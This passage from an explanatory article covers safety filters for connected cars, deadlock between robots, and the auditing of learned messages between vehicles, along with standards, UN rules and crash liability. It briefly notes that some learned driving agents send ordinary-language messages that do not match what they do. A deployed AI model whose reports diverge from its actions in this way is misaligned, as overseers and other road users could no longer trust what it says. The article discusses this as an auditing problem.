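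Delayed messages can also make the filter brake too gently. In the second row of the table, suppose the car measures the gap itself but learns the front car's speed from a message that is 200 milliseconds old. If the front car has braked at 8 m/s² since then, it has slowed to 13.4 m/s. The correct limit is now −2.7 m/s², but the filter brakes at only −1.7 m/s². An engineer who knows the longest possible delay can plan for the worst case. Smith and colleagues assume such a maximum and widen the safety margins in $h$, but the assumption fails if a message never arrives.

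The filter can only protect against what it has information about. Smith and colleagues' filter gets information about other vehicles from radio messages and about fixed obstacles from a map. Neither source includes pedestrians, so the proof doesn't cover them.

### When both cars wait

A filter can keep two cars safe by stopping both. At the crossing, each filter may hold its car back for as long as the other car could enter, so neither ever moves. *The Before, During, and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) proves that such deadlocks occur at the edge of the safe set, where the pull towards each robot's goal and the filter's push away from the other robots cancel out.

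In November 2026, *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (2026) treated robots that have to pass through a shared region. Two robots are safe if at least one of them is farther from the region than its braking distance plus a margin. A robot at 10 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² and keeps a margin of 2 metres needs

$$\frac{10^2}{2 \times 5} + 2 = 12 \text{ metres}.$$

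Either robot may come closer than that, but not both, so the condition is $\max(h_1, h_2) \ge 0$. An ordinary barrier function has to be smooth, but this maximum has a kink where $h_1 = h_2$. The paper therefore looks for a different function that couples the two robots.

*Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) breaks ties by changing the robots' speeds. If two robots are equally far from a doorway, one speeds up and the other slows down, for example until one is twice as fast. Even with the filter, cars from two makers would still need a shared rule or a message to agree on which one speeds up.

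### Staying safe without messages

An engineer can require that a machine stay safe even if it ignores every message. Messages may then save time, but a lost or false one can't cause a crash. Engineers would also have less to test, because they could check each of the 50 versions against a fixed set of assumptions about other cars, such as how hard they can brake, instead of testing 1,275 pairings. This works only if the filter relies solely on the car's own sensors, and Smith and colleagues' filter doesn't.

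The rule makes cars drive more slowly. Suppose a parked van hides a pedestrian until the car is 10 metres away. If the car reacts within half a second and brakes at 8 m/s², it can stop in time only from 33 km/h or less. From 50 km/h it needs 19 metres. If the car relied on a roadside unit's report that nobody was behind the van, it could pass at 50 km/h, but it would hit the pedestrian if the report were wrong. The rule therefore forbids driving faster than the car's own sensors allow, even when several senders agree.

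Lorries need more space between them if they must stay safe without messages. Suppose two lorries are travelling at 20 m/s and can both brake at 6 m/s². If a message lets the second one start braking 0.1 seconds after the first, the gap shrinks by 2 metres before both have stopped. If it relies on radar and takes 0.5 seconds, the gap shrinks by 10 metres. Lorries 6 metres apart are therefore safe with the message, but without it they collide at a speed difference of 3 m/s. The impact is fairly gentle, but several lorries may be following.

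A close platoon breaks the rule by design, because its gaps are too short to be safe without messages. If the link fails, the lorries need time to widen the gaps. Dropping back at 1 m/s, the second lorry takes four seconds to get from 6 to 10 metres behind the leader, which may brake before then. Platoon designers therefore have to choose between longer gaps and a link reliable enough to count as a safety device, like the brakes.

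Most robot arms have an easier fallback, because they can stop. But two arms carrying a heavy pot have to stop together, because if one stops first, the other may pull the pot out of its grip. Each arm could limit the force it applies, as arms that coordinate through contact already do, but it would then move more slowly.

### Can people audit learned messages?

If safety does depend on the messages, engineers have to find out what they mean. One method is *probing*. An engineer records many messages and the situations in which cars sent them, then trains a small separate network to predict a fact, such as the sender's speed, from the message alone. If the predictions are accurate on new recordings, the messages contain that fact.

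A successful probe shows that a message contains a fact, but not that the receiver uses it. Lowe and colleagues call the first signalling and the second listening. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) applies this distinction to language models that send each other lists of numbers instead of text, and observes that researchers have mostly judged such systems by how well they complete tasks. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the fact is missing, because the message may contain it in a form the probe can't read.

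Restricting the vocabulary makes the messages easier to audit. A message of four 32-bit numbers can take $2^{128}$ different values, too many to check. If cars can send only eight symbols, an engineer can list when they send each one and run the message-swapping test on all of them. But the restriction can hurt performance. Cars that sent discrete symbols did worse than CommNet's cars at the simulated junction, though this may be partly because they had to learn the symbols by trial and error.

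Small vocabularies aren't automatically readable either. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) automates the search for rules in learned messages, and notes that researchers haven't extensively studied how to interpret them. *Interpretable Emergent Language Using Inter-Agent Transformers* (2025) reports a learned language that people can understand. In its rescue task, a speaker guides a listener to survivors. The pair saved 65% of them, compared with 34% for the baseline, but with one added obstacle the pair saved 39% and the baseline 32%. The task is much simpler than a crossing, where the same message may have to mean different things to different cars.

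Requiring cars to send messages in ordinary language lets people read them, but the messages may not match what the cars do, as with some of Cui and colleagues' drivers. If an auditor records 300 messages announcing that a car will yield, and the car yields every time, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. At a busy crossing, a rate just under 1% could still mean several failures a day.

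All three methods describe only the software version that the auditor examined. The next round of training may change the code, so the audit has to start again.

### What standards and regulators require

Several safety standards apply to such cars, but they give little specific guidance on learned messages. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise although no part has broken. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) names two causes that the standard addresses, incomplete requirements and technical limitations. The standard would therefore seem to cover a receiver that misreads another maker's feature map. It works by reducing the number of unknown dangerous situations, and *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) adds that makers must also set up a process for monitoring vehicles in use. Monitoring matters here because new partners keep appearing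 on the road after a car is approved.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers risks specific to machine learning. According to UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence*, neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262, the older standard for electronic faults, addresses how learned models malfunction or how engineers should develop them.

UL 4600 deals more directly with vehicles that work together. It centres on a *safety case*, which *Autonomous Vehicle Technology*, from UL Standards & Engagement (ULSE), defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. ULSE's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) includes teams such as platoons in the scope. A maker may assess one vehicle as a member of a team, or the team as a whole, provided that no single vehicle becomes less safe.

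This works well for a platoon with one owner. It is harder for rivals, because they may not see each other's safety cases. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, written by a main contributor to the standard, explains that a maker doesn't have to show its safety case to outsiders. The assessor has to be independent but may work for the same company. So a maker whose cars exchange learned messages with a competitor's cars may have to base its safety argument on assumptions about a network it can't inspect.

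In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for automated driving. They are a regulation for countries such as Japan, South Korea and the EU's members, and a parallel text for a wider group that includes the United States and China. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the regulation binds the countries that apply it, while the parallel text is a template that countries may adopt. The regulation isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

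Under both texts, a maker has to show that its system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, the rules rely more on the maker's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after sale than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. Makers can therefore submit evidence about messages, but the rules don't specify what evidence to provide. The UN working group lists "connectivity considerations" among the topics that the first versions don't address, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG activities for 2026 and beyond*. Under proposed guidance, a maker may describe wireless links and any outside information its system needs to meet the rules. The working group has until January 2029, under its plan, to finish the final drafts of its next amendments.

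The UN provision on unreasonable disruption of traffic could apply to cars that wait for each other indefinitely. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises a British proposal to clarify that ordinary waiting, such as before a turn across traffic, doesn't violate the provision. A permanent standoff between two cars would be harder to defend as ordinary waiting.

### Who answers for a crash that two networks caused?

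Suppose two cars from different makers crash because each ranked itself first. Each car followed its own rules, and neither malfunctioned. If either had waited, there would have been no crash, so both makers' software contributed to it.

The UN rules leave this to national law. A proposed clarification, also summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, would have a maker investigate the root cause of any collision during testing and, before approval, fix anything in its system that contributed. After approval, makers report crashes to the authorities, and the law of the country where the crash happened applies.

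The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A court deciding whether a car was defective must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that connect to it. A maker would therefore have trouble defending itself by showing that its car was safe when tested alone. If two connected cars were both defective, an injured person can claim the full amount from either maker, and the makers then have to settle their shares. In Britain, under a 2018 law, the insurer of a self-driving car compensates the victim first and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible.

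These rules do more to help victims than to divide the blame. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN rules require a device that records safety-relevant data. To reconstruct a coordination failure, investigators would also need every message each car sent and received, and working copies of both cars' software versions. They could then replay the last seconds with a different message and check whether the car would have braked.

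With a hand-designed message, investigators can compare each field with what the sender did, and a published standard defines what the field should have contained. If makers agreed on how much each car has to brake in a conflict, investigators could also check which car braked too little. With a learned message, no published text defines the correct meaning, so it may be impossible to decide whether one car sent the wrong message or the other misread it.
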